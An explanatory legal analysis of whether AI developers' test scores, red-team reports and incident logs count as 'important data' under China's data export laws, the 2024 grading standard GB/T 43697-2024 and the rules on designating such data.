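# Whether AI evaluation results and incident records count as "important data" under China's data export rules

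## The records, the law and what counts as a data export

China restricts the export of two kinds of data: personal information and "important data". The second is a legal category covering data whose leak, alteration or misuse may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Anyone sending important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator. AI developers keep several kinds of safety records that might qualify as important data, and foreign evaluators, customers and researchers have reasons to ask for them.

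Suppose a developer in Shanghai has built a large language model and wants an evaluator in London to check its safety work. The developer plans to send three files: a table of test scores, a report by its red team (people or programs that attack a model to find its weaknesses) and a log of incidents since the model went on sale. Whether the developer needs the CAC's approval to send them depends largely on what the files contain.

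### What the files hold

The score table may fit on one page. Each row lists a test, the model version, the number of questions, the share the model got right and perhaps a few settings, such as how much randomness the developer allowed in the answers. Nothing in the table concerns a person. A percentage alone is hard to check, so the evaluator may also want the transcripts, which contain every prompt and answer, the mark for each answer, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). The term "evaluation result" covers both the one-page table and the transcripts, which might take up a gigabyte. The transcripts' contents also vary greatly with the subject tested, such as school mathematics or breaking into computer networks.

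A red-team report consists mostly of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards and the model's answers, which may include attack code or steps towards making a dangerous substance. It also records how often the prompts worked and which filters were running. Until the developer fixes the weakness, the report also serves as instructions for exploiting it.

The incident log comes from real use, so it contains information about users and business customers. An entry gives a time, a model version and an account of what went wrong, usually with the conversation in which it happened. Entries with the conversation also contain the user's words, an account number or network address, and the name of the business customer that built the model into its product. An entry about a hospital's chatbot may include a patient's symptoms, and one about a power company's maintenance assistant may include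 part of a network diagram.

### Three laws and three tiers

The export rules come from three statutes. The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025, sets security duties for anyone who runs a network. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers all kinds of data and classifies them by the harm they could cause. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) protects information about identified or identifiable people but excludes anonymised information.

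None of them has a category for AI test results or incident records. The 2025 amendment added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. In CSET's English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), that article commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and assessment, which should mean more such records, but it has no rule on who may see them. The Data Security Law counts any record of information "in electronic or other form" as data, according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. A prose report is therefore data, just as a database is, whatever its title.

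Article 21 of the same law sets up the grading. The highest grade is core data, which bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests, and which the state regulates more strictly. Important data come next. The 2024 national standard on data grading, which Huld (2024) describes in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data*, defines general data as everything else.

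Personal information can appear in any of the three tiers, so an incident log can be general data and still contain personal information, which has its own export rules. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, as the owner of a popular chatbot may, takes on some of the duties of an important data handler, such as naming a senior manager responsible for data security. Having these duties does not make the company's files important data.

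### The definition of important data

The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law both use the term "important data" without defining it. The definition is in Article 62(4) of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2025. The Chinese text, the State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), and the English of Sabio (2024), in *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, agree on its two halves:

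- The data belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale.
- If someone tampers with the data, destroys or leaks them, or illegally obtains or uses them, the result may directly endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

On a plain reading, the first half of the definition excludes very little, since almost any file belongs to some field. Whether data qualifies therefore depends mostly on the second half, particularly the words "may" and "directly". "May" means the harm need not be likely. "Directly" makes the test stricter, but it is not among the eight terms that Article 62 defines. If a red-team report would help a stranger attack a bank, for example, the developer could argue that the stranger does the harm and the report only contributes. The definition weakens that argument by including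 illegal use among the triggering events, since illegal use always involves a wrongdoer. It remains unclear how many further steps can lie between the leak and the damage before the harm is no longer direct.

DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) calls the definition of important data "notoriously broad" and finds that most industry standards offer general principles where companies need item-by-item criteria. The 2024 national standard narrows the definition somewhat. It has an annex of factors for identifying important data and, Huld reports, a note that data affecting only the organisation itself or individual citizens are generally not important. A poor evaluation score that would harm only the developer's reputation fits that note well.

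*中国のデータ安全管理規制と輸出管理規制との重畳適用について* (2021), an analysis by CISTEC, a Japanese centre on trade controls, notes that the November 2021 draft of the Regulations included technical data on export-controlled items in its definition of important data. The final Article 62(4) lists no specific types of data and gives only the general test.

According to DLA Piper, once a regulator agrees that a company holds important data, the company must process the data on systems with a security rating of level 3 or above under China's national protection scheme, audit its data security every year and obtain approval before any transfer abroad. Under the Data Security Law, fines for exporting important data in breach of the rules start at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), and the authorities may suspend the business. However, a company need not seek an assessment for data unless a department or region has told the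 company, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

### What counts as an export

Emailing the files to London is plainly an export, and so is leaving them on a server in Shanghai and giving someone in London a password. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued its assessment rules in July 2022, it also answered questions from the press about them. The CAC's *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* describes two main situations. In one, a data handler transmits or stores abroad data that it collected and generated in its operations in China. In the other, the data stay in China, but an institution, organisation or person abroad can access them or call them up. On a literal reading, giving an evaluator abroad a working login is an export even if the evaluator never uses it.

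The draft guide for the car industry that China's Ministry of Transport posted in June 2025, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）* (2025), was more specific about remote access, naming querying, retrieving, downloading and exporting data stored in China. Eight authorities published the final guide on 3 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *New guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026). Viewing a shared dashboard would count as querying. A video call in which the developer scrolls through the incident log probably would too, though neither text mentions screen-sharing.

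The car guide's draft also listed direct collection by a foreign organisation as a form of export, even though nobody in China sends the data. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to foreign organisations that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. According to *China's Data Regulator Significantly Relaxes CBDT Regime*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster on the CAC's 2024 changes, the regulator also treats direct collection by these organisations as an export. If the London evaluator recruited volunteers in Chengdu and recorded their chats with the model, it would itself be exporting their personal information.

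CSET's translator explains that the Chinese term for "abroad" means outside the borders of the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A developer that forwards the log to its own Hong Kong office has exported it. It is less clear whether the developer exports the red-team report if the evaluator flies an employee to Shanghai to read it in a meeting room. The employee is inside the border but the evaluator is outside it, and the CAC's wording does not specify which location matters.

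Where the record was created also matters. Article 37 of the Regulations applies to important data that a handler collects or generates while operating in China, and a "handler" is whoever independently decides why and how to process the data. When a red-team contractor works to the developer's instructions, the developer is normally the handler. But if the London evaluator designs its own test, runs it over the internet and adds up the scores in London, the table of scores is a foreign record and the developer has not exported it. The model's answers still came from a server in China, and the CAC's first situation, read literally, covers them.

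### The three procedures

Chinese law offers three procedures for exporting data, but important data can be exported only through the security assessment, in which the CAC reviews the planned export and approves or refuses it. For the standard contract, the exporter signs an agreement in the CAC's wording with the foreign recipient and files it with the provincial office. For certification, a specialised body vouches for the exporter's protection of personal information. The CAC's certification rules were the last of the three sets of rules to take effect, on 1 January 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *China's Data Outbound Rules Update*, 2025).

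The thresholds come from the CAC's Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, in force since 22 March 2024 (the 2024 Provisions), which Hao (2024) translates in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. For most developers they work out as follows, counting people from 1 January of the current year:

| What leaves China | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
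| Personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive personal information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| General data with no personal information | None |

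The rule is stricter for operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power or finance whose failure would gravely harm the country. They need an assessment to export any amount of personal information, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions include exports necessary for a contract with the person concerned or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency.

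The third row of the table can apply to even a short incident log, because it has no minimum and sensitive personal information includes medical details, financial accounts and a person's movements. Exporting a single identifiable patient's conversation with the hospital chatbot requires a standard contract or certification. The developer can avoid that requirement by truly anonymising the entry. Anonymising does much less to keep a record from being important data, because that definition depends on the harm a leak could do. A diagram of a power company's network is just as useful to an attacker after the engineer's name has been removed from it.

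The developer hopes its records fall in the last row. In answers from April 2025, which Geopolitechs translates in *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, the CAC confirmed that the export rules cover only important data and personal information, and that general data may in principle cross the border freely. Under the 2024 Provisions, data from international trade, academic cooperation and similar activities likewise need no export procedure if they contain neither kind. This exemption covers a joint safety study with a foreign university only if the test records are not important data, so the developer still has to determine whether they are.

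### Other rules that can stop a file

Article 63 of the Regulations leaves state secrets to the Law on Guarding State Secrets and related rules. Controlled technology falls under export control law, which CISTEC notes also covers technical data. The Data Security Law applies export control law to data in controlled categories. A red-team report containing the design details of a controlled product could therefore need an export licence even if it is not important data.

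Two further limits apply whatever tier a record belongs to. Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The developer would therefore need approval to comply with a foreign judge's order for the incident log, even if the log were harmless. Under Article 16 of the Regulations, a company that provides services to a state agency or a critical infrastructure operator may not pass on data from that work without the client's consent, so the developer would need the power company's consent before sharing the entry about it.

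## How the 2024 national standard identifies important data

The definition in the Regulations gives no examples of important data, so a developer has to look for them in the 2024 national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading*. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued it on 15 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 October that year. Under its scope clause, regulators use the standard to write grading rules for their own fields, and companies use it as a reference. It does not cover state secrets or military data.

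### Status and origin

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended. CISTEC, which translated the rules on important data into Japanese in August 2024, compares such standards to guidelines, so a company does not break the law merely by grading its files differently. Ignoring the standard would still be unwise, because companies in sectors without recognised grading rules are expected to follow it, according to Huld. A 2025 national standard on assessing data security risks also refers to it.

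Annex G of the standard lists the factors for identifying important data. Nine of the standard's ten annexes are informative, which means they offer reference material. Annex G is the only normative one, which means that anyone who applies the standard has to apply it too, but this does not make it law.

Annex G began as a separate project. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, first tried to define important data in May 2017, in draft guidelines on assessing data exports that Zhong Lun's *China Issued Draft Important Data Identification Guidelines* describes. An appendix to that draft listed 28 types of important data, according to JETRO's *重要データの識別・認定* (2022), a guide from Japan's trade promotion body. Work on a standard devoted to important data began in April 2021. CISTEC lists drafts from January, March and May 2022, after which the project ended without an approved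 text. Linklaters' *China* (2024), a law firm's note on the final standard, treats Annex G as the place where those rules now appear.

The abandoned drafts have no legal force, but they help interpret phrases that survived into Annex G. TC260 consulted on the January draft until 13 March 2022 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China clarifies scope of “critical data” in cross-border data protection regime*, 2022). The March draft was internal and became known because one of its drafters showed it to his WeChat followers (Linklaters, *Key drafter reveals internal re-cut of Guideline for Identification of Critical Data*).

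### Clause 6.5 and the degrees of harm

Annex G opens with a condition: important data must satisfy clause 6.5(b), the standard's grading rule. The clause assumes that a leak, or another of the events in the legal definition, has already happened. The company then asks what suffers directly, and how badly. The likelihood of the leak plays no part. In CISTEC's translation, the grades work out like this:

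| What suffers | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| The public interest | Core | Important | General |
| The rights of an organisation or individual | General | General | General |

The standard treats data as important if they would do serious harm to the economy, social order or the public interest, or even ordinary harm to national security. The same level of harm can therefore make a file important data when it affects national security but not when it affects only the economy, so much of the argument over a borderline file will be about which of these interests it would harm.

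A draft guide for financial information services, reprinted by the law firm Global Law Office, sets a much lower threshold for ordinary harm to national security than for serious harm to the economy. Ordinary harm to national security means a threat to political, military, economic, technological or resource security, among others. Serious harm to the economy can mean a direct effect on a whole city, on several companies in an industry or on a very large number of users, with serious consequences for the industry's development. Economic harm that reaches few users and companies, in a small area and for a short time, is only ordinary. The guide is a draft for one sector and does not govern AI developers. But if other regulators also treat any "threat" to technological security as ordinary harm, the first row of the table will cover far more files than the next three.

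The top four rows cover four of the seven alternative conditions in clause 6.5(b). Two more largely repeat the legal definition, but add depth and importance to its criteria of precision and scale. The seventh is that the industry's regulator has assessed the data as important.

The bottom row fits the standard's note that data affecting only one organisation or individual are generally not important data. JETRO's guide concluded from the same principle in the March 2022 draft that a file does not qualify just because a company believes it is important to the company. Linklaters also read the successive drafts as shifting from the everyday records of a single business to datasets that cover several companies or a whole industry.

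The word "generally" allows exceptions, though, and a note to the grading table suggests one. According to the note, large-scale damage to the rights of people or organisations may also affect national security, the economy, social order or the public interest. A developer whose chatbot has 100 million users therefore cannot assume that its incident log affects only its own interests.

### The factors that could reach AI records

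Annex G has 18 factors, lettered a to r. Most concern matters far from a software company's work, such as territorial waters, strategic reserves, nuclear sites and polar exploration. Seven could plausibly apply to an AI developer's safety records.

| Factor | Data it covers | Examples in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| f | Data bearing on China's scientific strength, international competitiveness or export-controlled items | Major innovations, designs of controlled items, source code, experimental data, test reports |
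| g | Data on how critical information infrastructure runs and is protected, usable for a cyberattack on it | System configurations, network layouts, emergency plans, assessments, audit logs |
| h | Undisclosed attack methods, ways of making attack tools or supporting information, usable against key targets | Lists of sensitive customers, undisclosed purchases, undisclosed major vulnerabilities |
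| n | Data on biotechnology, genetic information, epidemics or laboratory safety, or usable for biological weapons or terrorism | Important biological resources, basic research on drug-resistant microbes |
| o | Data on the economy as a whole or its key fields, industrial competitiveness, threats to public safety or life, or group activity, feeling and thinking | Unpublished statistics, trade secrets of key enterprises |
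| p | Data on the health of a national or regional population, disease, or food and drug safety | Treatment records of large numbers of people, tests of particular drugs |
| q | Other data that may affect security in 17 named fields, AI among them | None |

The Chinese wording of every factor except r appears in CSA大中华区's *数据分类分级实践指南 2.0* (2024), a handbook from the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Under factor i, on the environment, data qualify if they reflect basic environmental conditions *or* if someone could use them to cause an environmental incident. Factors g and h also have two parts, but neither the Chinese wording nor CISTEC's translation has an "or" between them, so the natural reading is that data must meet both. An audit log from a power company would then meet factor g only if an attacker could use it against the infrastructure. An unpublished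 prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would meet factor h only if it could help in an attack on a "key target". Annex G does not define "key target" or the point at which a vulnerability becomes "major".

The "assessments" in factor g are assessments of infrastructure systems. They might include a test of a model built into a power company's control room. A test of a language model does not qualify merely because the same Chinese word can describe both it and an infrastructure assessment.

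Factor n is easier to meet, because usefulness for making biological weapons is one of several alternatives. That alternative depends on whether the data contain anything a weapon-maker could use, not on whether they came from a safety test or a model wrote them.

Factor o is the vaguest of the seven. Linklaters called its phrase "business secrets of key enterprises" vague when it appeared in the March 2022 draft, and the phrase remains in the final text. The handbook from CSA Greater China Region treats the loss of trade secrets as a harm to the organisation itself, which would put them in the bottom row of the grading table. The same secret can apparently move up if its owner is a "key enterprise", a term Annex G doesn't define. The wording on group feeling is just as vague, because a great deal of ordinary journalism could affect how a large group feels, as could an unpublished account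 of a chatbot insulting an ethnic minority.

Factor p is relevant mainly to incident logs from medical products. Older healthcare guidelines suggested that even one patient's medical data could count as important data. Linklaters thought the March 2022 draft had probably abandoned that reading, since it referred to the health of national or regional groups and the treatment of the mass of the population. The final factor keeps that emphasis on large numbers of people, but it also keeps the reference to tests of a specific drug, and data from those tests can belong to a single company.

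Factor q explicitly mentions AI. Linklaters found no such reference in the leaked version it compared with the final text, and linked the addition to China's first rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The annex does not define AI security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the phrase could mean protecting models from attackers, keeping them from doing harm, or both. Nearly every record in the Shanghai developer's three files relates to one or the other.

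A note to factor q refers to the standard's list of national security considerations, which includes AI security alongside critical infrastructure and cyberspace. Data that meet factor q therefore belong in the top row of the grading table, where ordinary harm is enough for data to count as important. Factor r, the residual factor for the economy, social order and the public interest, requires serious harm. On its own, factor q could cover almost any AI safety record. The main limit is clause 6.5(b), which requires that the leak itself directly harm national security.

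### Whose test reports does factor f mean?

Factor f is the only one that names experimental data and test reports. Its examples start with data that reflect major national achievements in innovation, or that describe the design principles, processes or production methods of items whose export China bans or restricts. They then list source code, chip layouts, technical plans, important parameters, experimental data and test reports. It is unclear whether this last list stands alone or covers only data about the export-controlled items.

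Linklaters takes the narrower view. Its summary of factor f limits the examples to source code or important parameters "of these items", meaning export-controlled ones. The drafting history gives this reading some support. According to Freshfields' *What Chinese data is important*, the January 2022 draft listed controlled items, with design principles, technological processes and production methods as examples, under a separate heading from scientific information affecting competitiveness. By March the drafters had merged the two headings. In JETRO's translation of the merged version, source code, experimental data and test reports come directly after the production methods of controlled items, so it is easy to read them as further examples of information about those items.

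The grammar of the final Chinese text favors the broader reading, under which test reports need not concern controlled items. The phrase about controlled items ends with 的数据, which makes everything before it a description of "data". After a comma, 以及涉及 ("as well as … involving") begins a second phrase, which also ends with 的数据. A drafter who wanted to cover only test reports on controlled items could have put them in the first phrase, next to production methods. CISTEC's translation also separates the two phrases. The 2021 draft of the Regulations offers weaker support. In JETRO's translation, the draft lists AI achievements that directly affect national security or economic competitiveness beside data on controlled items, without requiring that the AI also be controlled. The State Council left that list out of the final Regulations, so it is limited evidence.

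On the narrow reading, the developer in Shanghai can settle factor f by checking whether the model or any technology described in the files is on an export control list. CISTEC takes the relevant lists to be those under the Export Control Law and the separate catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. If neither the model nor the technology is listed, the test reports fall outside factor f. If the technology is listed, the reports meet the factor and may also need an export licence.

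On the wide reading, searching the lists is not enough, but the factor still does not cover every test report. It gives test reports as examples of the data described in its opening words, so they must relate to scientific strength, competitiveness or controlled items. A safety certificate for an office lift, for example, is a test report that has nothing to do with any of these. Scores on public benchmarks reveal little about China's scientific strength that outsiders could not measure themselves, but the experimental data behind an unreleased training method at a leading Chinese laboratory might reveal a lot.

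The wide reading fits the wording better, and a cautious developer should follow it. The two readings differ most for detailed, unpublished results from the strongest models. They usually lead to the same answer for a routine score table.

### Why one factor is not enough

The last line of Annex G provides, in effect, that data with any one of the factors *can* be identified as important. Read with the annex's opening reference to clause 6.5(b), this creates a two-step test. The data must match a factor, and their leak or misuse must do direct harm of the required degree. A test report could meet factor f because it concerns a product that competes abroad, but still be general data because the worst result of a leak would be some lost sales for the developer.

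Linklaters reports that the drafter who released the March 2022 text wrote on WeChat that the factors for identifying important data all rest on protecting national security, and that the type of data alone does not decide whether it is important. Huld adds that the degree of harm to national security, the economy, social order or the public interest is measured against the interests of the country, society or industry as a whole, not those of the company that lost the data.

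Another principle is that when data could affect several interests, the most severe effect decides the grade, which tends to make grades higher. If a red-team report would embarrass its developer, cost a few customers some money and expose a national payment system, the effect on the payment system decides its grade. JETRO's guide advises companies to apply the criteria somewhat strictly and to ask the regulator when they cannot decide. This is sensible for storing and protecting files, but a company's own cautious label is not a designation by an authority.

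### Derived and combined data

Most evaluation results are what the standard calls derived data, which Huld defines as data produced by processing such as statistics, correlation, mining, aggregation or de-identification. The standard provides for grading derived data in its own right, as it does for single data items and whole datasets. A score table therefore need not have the same grade as the transcripts behind it. Annex I, an informative annex, offers reference material on grading derived data. The September 2022 consultation draft had a similar annex, according to the law firm Han Kun's commentary *《信息安全技术 网络数据分类分级要求》（征求意见稿）要点解读* (2022).

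The key property of derived data is depth, which the standard uses to mean how far processing has brought out hidden or detailed information about the data's subject. Averaging 5,000 answers into one percentage removes detail, while sorting the same answers to show which prompts defeat which bank's chatbot adds it, even though the result is also a table of statistics and may be just as short.

Combining data can also raise its grade. Companies have to consider the security effects of combining data from several fields, groups or regions, as well as the grade of each piece. A single incident at one power company may be general data, but three hundred such incidents, sorted by the type of equipment that failed, could show an attacker where a whole region's grid is weak.

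The CSA大中华区 handbook lists events that should prompt a company to change the grade of its data. It suggests a higher grade after data are merged, when they cover more people or organisations than before, or when growth in volume changes who would be harmed or how badly. Its examples of scale are personal information on 100,000 people, a million records and a terabyte of system monitoring data. These are not legal thresholds, and a much smaller incident log could still matter because of its contents.

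The same table suggests a lower grade once data have been published, masked or stripped of identities. Factor h covers undisclosed attack methods and vulnerabilities, so publication clearly affects whether it applies. Removing names may do little to lower the grade of data like the power company's network diagram. Data that are downgraded do not necessarily fall to the lowest grade.

### A 2026 draft that grades applications

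GB/T 43697-2024 is easy to confuse with a newer draft standard that has a similar name. On 15 July 2026 TC260 released a draft on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, which China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes. Developers and operators would classify an application by its setting, its task, and its degree of capability and autonomy, then place it on one of five levels, from low to extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks to cyber systems, information and the physical world, along with cognitive and ethical risks.

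The draft grades the application, whereas the 2024 standard grades the data. An application's level depends on both the probability and the severity of a risk, while the data's grade depends only on the damage that would result if it were leaked or misused. A hospital chatbot could therefore rank high under the draft while its monthly table of error rates remains general data. Conversely, a low-risk customer service bot may produce a transcript containing an undisclosed flaw in a bank's payment system, and the bot's low level would not lower the transcript's grade.

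## Who designates important data, and what applies when nobody has

A developer can use Annex G to identify which of its files could be important data, but government departments and regions decide which ones are. Until one of them has designated the data as important, the developer does not have to file for a security assessment on that ground. This rule benefits AI developers more than most, because no national department appears to have published a catalogue of important data for AI models or services.

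### From catalogue to confirmation

Article 29 of the State Council's Regulations assigns the first step in designation to the national data security coordination mechanism, a body that China's central leadership for national security sets up under the Data Security Law. The mechanism brings ministries together to draw up catalogues of important data. Each region and department then decides on a specific catalogue for its own territory or work and for the industries it oversees.

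Data handlers must also identify their important data under the relevant state rules and report them. The authority must promptly notify the data handler or publish its decision if it confirms that the data are important. According to Lusheng Law Firm's *CAC Reaffirms Identification Rules For Important Data* (2025), the authority usually issues its rules first, then the data handler reports what it holds, and then the authority confirms which data are important.

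Han Kun's *春和景明，波澜不惊* (2024), a commentary on the 2024 Provisions, reports that Shanghai's telecoms regulator had completed these steps by early 2024. The regulator had several leading telecom and internet companies identify their important and core data, settled a first catalogue for the city's industry, and submitted it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). A regulator can therefore develop a catalogue with a few selected companies, which will know about it well before their competitors do.

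It is less clear who would do this for AI. The Data Security Law names the authorities for eight fields as data security regulators: industry, telecommunications, transport, finance, natural resources, health, education, and science and technology. The list is open-ended, but AI is not on it. A chatbot developer could plausibly fall under the industry, telecoms or science authorities, and a developer of medical AI under the health authorities as well. Article 29 does not specify where a company should send its report if no department clearly covers its field. Under Article 32, which deals with mergers and bankruptcies, a company in that situation reports to the coordination mechanism at provincial level or above.

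### The exemption in Article 2

Under Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions, in Hao's translation, data handlers "shall identify and declare important data in accordance with relevant provisions". But if no department or region has told the handler that the data are important, or announced it publicly, the handler is "not required to declare security assessment" for them as important data.

Article 37 of the Regulations repeats the exemption in nearly the same words. The repetition matters because the CAC wrote the 2024 Provisions and could amend them, while the Regulations come from the State Council, which ranks above the CAC. The 2024 Provisions override the CAC's 2022 assessment rules where the two conflict.

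The exemption only removes the need for an assessment on the ground that the data is important data. An incident log with the medical details of 10,000 patients still needs an assessment, even if no authority has designated it as important data, because it reaches the threshold for sensitive personal information.

Treating the publication of Annex G as an announcement that AI data is important would stretch the wording too far. The annex lists factors by which data *can* be identified as important, and the standards bodies that issued it were not designating any particular data. A ministry's catalogue with an entry for, say, unpublished red-team reports on large models would be much closer to a public announcement.

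### The search for a national AI catalogue

In May 2025 the CAC gave manufacturing, telecommunications, natural resources and statistics as examples of sectors that already had official rules, according to China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025). Two more sets of national rules followed in 2026, the car export guide and a guide for financial information services that six departments published on 13 June. Han Kun's *从原则到细则* (2026) describes the financial guide as turning the general principles of the Regulations into workable rules for one field.

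None of these is a catalogue for AI models or services, and no national department was known to have issued one by December 2026. A ministry could have issued one unnoticed in the autumn, or sent one only to selected companies. Beijing's free trade zone has an export list that covers AI training data, but that list is local. The July 2026 draft standard on AI security assigns grades to applications and does not designate data as important.

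An AI company may still come under another sector's rules. A new version of MIIT's 2021 telecoms guide, *电信领域重要数据识别指南*, is in the last stage before approval. A developer that also runs a telecoms business would have to check its files against that guide. The hospital and power company entries in the incident log may likewise fall under the rules for those sectors.

### Does a developer still have to check?

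Lawyers disagree about what a company must do before any authority has contacted it. On the narrow reading, a company that has received no notice and whose field has no catalogue can send an AI record abroad without approval, and need not check whether the record might be important data. On the broad reading, the company must still check its files against Annex G and report any that match.

Under both readings, the exemption in Article 2 applies, so the Shanghai developer does not need approval today to export a file that nobody has designated. The readings differ on checking and reporting, which can still affect exports because reporting a file may lead an authority to designate it.

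The narrow reading rests mainly on the CAC's answers of 30 May 2025. According to China Briefing's summary, a company commits no violation by failing to identify or report important data if its sector has no identification standards and no authority has told it to report. Lusheng Law Firm draws the same conclusion and adds that such a company need not give the data heightened protection. In *China promulgated the Provisions on Promoting and Standardizing Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024), Yin, Zhang and Deng had already read Article 2 of the Provisions to mean that companies "do not need to speculate or guess" about their data. Fangda Partners' *China's New Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) likewise links the duty to identify and report important data to whether regulators have first published a catalogue or its scope, or notified companies of either.

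It makes more sense to read the CAC's April and May 2025 answers together. Annex G sets out how to identify important data, and the May answers explain when a company can be at fault for not doing so. Annex G could be read as an identification standard for AI, since it applies across sectors and mentions AI in factor q. The CAC seemed to support this reading in April, when it told companies to identify important data using the annex, according to Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025). But if a general standard were enough, the CAC's assurance would have protected nobody, because every sector in China would already have had a standard by the time of the May answers, when the 2024 standard had been in force for eight months.

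A more serious weakness is that the May answers are guidance, not law. Under Article 57 of the Regulations, a company that fails to identify and report important data can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the consequences are serious. The telecoms authorities and the police can impose these fines, as well as the CAC. A developer could cite the CAC's answers in its defence, and they would probably carry weight, but the Regulations don't oblige the police to follow them.

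The history of Article 2 favours the broad reading. Han Kun's comparison of the texts shows that the CAC's September 2023 draft contained only the exemption. The final version added the duty to identify and report important data before the exemption, and the State Council later wrote the same duty into the Regulations. That duty seems to have little purpose if companies could simply wait for a notice. Han Kun concluded in March 2024 that companies still needed to identify their important data, and suggested using Annex G where a sector or region had no working procedure. JD Supra's *China Publishes Finalized Regulation for Administration of Network Data Security*, a legal note on the Regulations, goes further and states that companies must report "potential important data", after which the authorities decide.

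Another argument comes from the grammar of Article 37. Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions puts the duty and the exemption in separate sentences, while Article 37 joins them with "but": the handler identifies and reports important data under the state rules, *but* no authority has told it or announced that the data are important. On a literal reading, only a company that has already reported can use the exemption.

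However, both versions require the company to report under the relevant state rules. If a field has no such rules, the company has no form to fill in, no deadline and, for AI, no obvious office to report to. The May 2025 answers also came after Han Kun's commentary and the Regulations, and they directly address the case of a company that has not reported because its field has no rules. The narrow reading therefore better describes how the CAC currently applies the law.

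Even if the literal reading of Article 37 were correct, it would not delay an export much. The Regulations require the authority to respond promptly if it confirms that data are important, but they set no fixed deadline and do not treat silence as confirmation. On the wording alone, a developer that reported its red-team findings on Monday and heard nothing could send them to London on Tuesday. Few lawyers would recommend this, because the developer would have just described the findings as potentially important.

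### Rules that nobody has published

A stronger argument for the broad reading is that a ministry may have drawn up an AI catalogue even though none is public. According to China Briefing's summary of the May answers, some departments may communicate their rules through meetings, internal documents or direct notices.

An unpublished catalogue sent only to other companies should not affect the developer's exports, because it is neither a notice to the developer nor a public announcement. A statement made at a meeting is harder to classify. Suppose an MIIT official tells a group of AI companies that the ministry considers unpublished red-team reports on large models to be important data, and one of the developer's engineers is present. Neither the 2024 Provisions nor the Regulations require a notice to be in writing, so the developer could hardly claim that it had not been told. It would be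 sensible for the developer to keep a record of such meetings and ask the regulator for written confirmation.

The CAC's 2026 answers do not seem to have changed any of this. The set published on 30 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration released guide on cross-border data security management*, 2026) concerns personal information. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) explains that a company using standard contracts or certification must apply for an assessment once its exports since 1 January pass the volume thresholds, and that the assessment will include the data it sent by those routes. A developer that exports its incident log in monthly instalments would need to keep a running total.

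MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the July set answered three common compliance questions and describes it as an effort to make existing rules more predictable. Mok's *Legislation Roundup* (2026) identifies the set's subject as transfers of human resources information. Neither account mentions a new rule on identifying important data.

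### If designation comes later

A record that needs no approval today may need it next year if it is designated important data in the meantime. Ding (2025), in *One Key Take-Away from FAQ on Cross-Border Data Transfers*, interprets the May answers as ruling out punishment for exports made before any rules or notice applied. Designation would affect what the developer sends afterwards. A red-team report already emailed to London as a single file would be a completed export, but if the developer had given the evaluator a login to a live database, each query after designation would be a new export of important data.

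The company then has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to continue exporting, but lawyers count the two months from different dates. China Briefing and Loeb count from when the company learns that its data are important. Ding counts from an earlier date, when the authority publishes its classification rules or tells companies to begin identifying data, so the company must both identify its data and apply within the two months.

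Suppose a ministry published an AI catalogue on 1 March and confirmed on 1 June that the developer's red-team report fell under it. Ding's deadline would be 1 May, a month before the confirmation, while China Briefing's would be 1 August. A cautious developer would work to the earlier date. The two probably disagree because the rules don't make clear whether a matching entry in a published catalogue is enough to designate a company's data, or whether the authority must first confirm the match.

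Some export lists cover important data that regulators designate later. The credit-reporting chapter of a 2025 list on the website of China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2025) includes any important data that the sector's regulator gives notice of or publishes. The Beijing government's list has a similar entry for whatever the car industry's regulators designate. These entries let a new designation take effect under the list without an amendment.

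Regulators can also intervene without designating data as important. Under Article 12 of the 2024 Provisions, local cyberspace offices can order a company to correct problems if they find relatively high risks in the data it is sending abroad. Article 11 requires exporters to protect the data and to report actual or possible security incidents. Han Kun stresses that the exemptions remove the filing procedures but not these duties.

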